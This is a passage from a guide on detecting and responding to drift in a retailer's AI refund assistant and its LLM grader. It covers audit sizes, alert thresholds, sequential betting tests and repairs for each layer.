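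Even a small set can be useful for detecting drift. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

An upgraded grading model can stop separating good work from bad. This is worse than a shift in the average grade, and the average can hide it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used three pairs of models to grade research proposals. After an upgrade from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed. The new model still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, so its reviews looked normal. Adjusting the average could not have restored the missing differences between scores.

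One recommendation is to audit about 200 grading calls before replacing a grader. If the new grader is only stricter or more lenient than the old one, the company can recalibrate the scores. If it ranks cases differently, the company has to grade the old cases again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the company shouldn't use it.

Testing a grader on old replies won't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader may agree less with people when the cases change. A grader that learned its standards from questions about shoes may misjudge replies about a new electrical range, yet still do well on the 200 old ones. The retailer should also have staff grade a few randomly chosen recent replies each week, without seeing the model's grades.

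### An alert rule for the refund assistant

The retailer grades 100 random replies a day and normally passes 94%. With n graded replies, the standard error of the pass rate is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / n).

The standard error for one day is 2.4 percentage points, so a fall to 90% is only about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. Over a week of 700 replies, the standard error is 0.9 points, so the same fall is about 4.5 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

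A daily test at the usual 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05 ≈ 18). It would also be slow to detect a real drop. If the true rate had fallen to 90%, a two-sided test would raise an alarm on only about four days in ten.

Two limits work better:

- Raise an alarm at once if 84 or fewer of the day's 100 replies pass.
- At the end of each week, raise an alarm if at least 61 of the 700 replies have failed, which is a pass rate of about 91% or lower.

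If nothing has changed, these limits together give a false alarm about once every four years. A fall to 90% that lasts a full week will exceed the weekly limit nearly nine times in ten. Detection can take up to several days, so serious events such as an attempted forbidden refund need a separate alarm that doesn't depend on a statistical test.

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the normal rate really is 94%. If one promotional email causes 50 customers to ask the same question, the replies to them are likely to fail together, which makes false alarms more common. Setting a separate limit for each type of request also adds false alarms, so the retailer should require stronger evidence before each limit triggers an alarm.

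Checking the statistics after every reply makes false alarms much more likely, because someone who keeps looking will eventually see an unusual run of results by chance. When Li repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after each new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

A method that allows constant checking works like a series of bets. The software starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If W_n is its wealth after n observations and there has been no change, then

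Pr(W_n ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the software raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, and the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however often anyone checks. In Li's comparison, a version of this method with a 10% limit raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams. The weekly rule is easier to explain to staff and is probably good enough for 100 graded replies a day.

### What to do after an alarm

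Suppose 63 replies fail in one week. Before looking for the cause, the retailer should decide whether the assistant can safely keep acting. If the failures involve refunds, the harness can send every refund to Priya's queue while the assistant continues to answer simple questions. This takes staff time, but it limits the damage until the retailer knows how large the fault is.

Next, someone identifies the layer causing the drift by checking the changes recorded in the manifest and then comparing the signals. If the pass rate within each type of request is steady, the mix of requests has changed. If the fixed replies now get different grades, the grader has changed. If the retailer's own test prompts give different results while the documents, prompt and harness are the same, the model service is the most likely cause. Several causes may be present at once, so the other signals still need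 checking after one cause is found.

The repair depends on the layer:

| Layer | Repair |
|---|---|
| Model service | Switch to another tested model or send cases to staff, and give the provider examples |
| Requests | Add the missing rule to the register, or staff for the extra exceptions |
| Source documents | Restore the approved version and update the search index |
| Permissions | Remove the addition and search the log for actions that used it |
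| Grader | Restore the old grader, or recalibrate the new one, and grade the affected replies again |

If the cause is in one of the retailer's own releases, the retailer rolls back to the previous one. It can't roll back a provider's servers, which is a good reason to keep a second tested model available. When staff search the log for affected customers, they should correct wrong refusals as well as wrong payments.

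Some monitors, including the one Leshin and colleagues built, adopt the new behaviour as their baseline after an alarm. This prevents repeated alarms about one change but could make a fault look normal, so the retailer should keep the old baseline until someone has decided the new behaviour is acceptable. Finally, the retailer adds the request that exposed the fault to the regression suite and, if the fault could return without a release, to the prompts it sends every morning.
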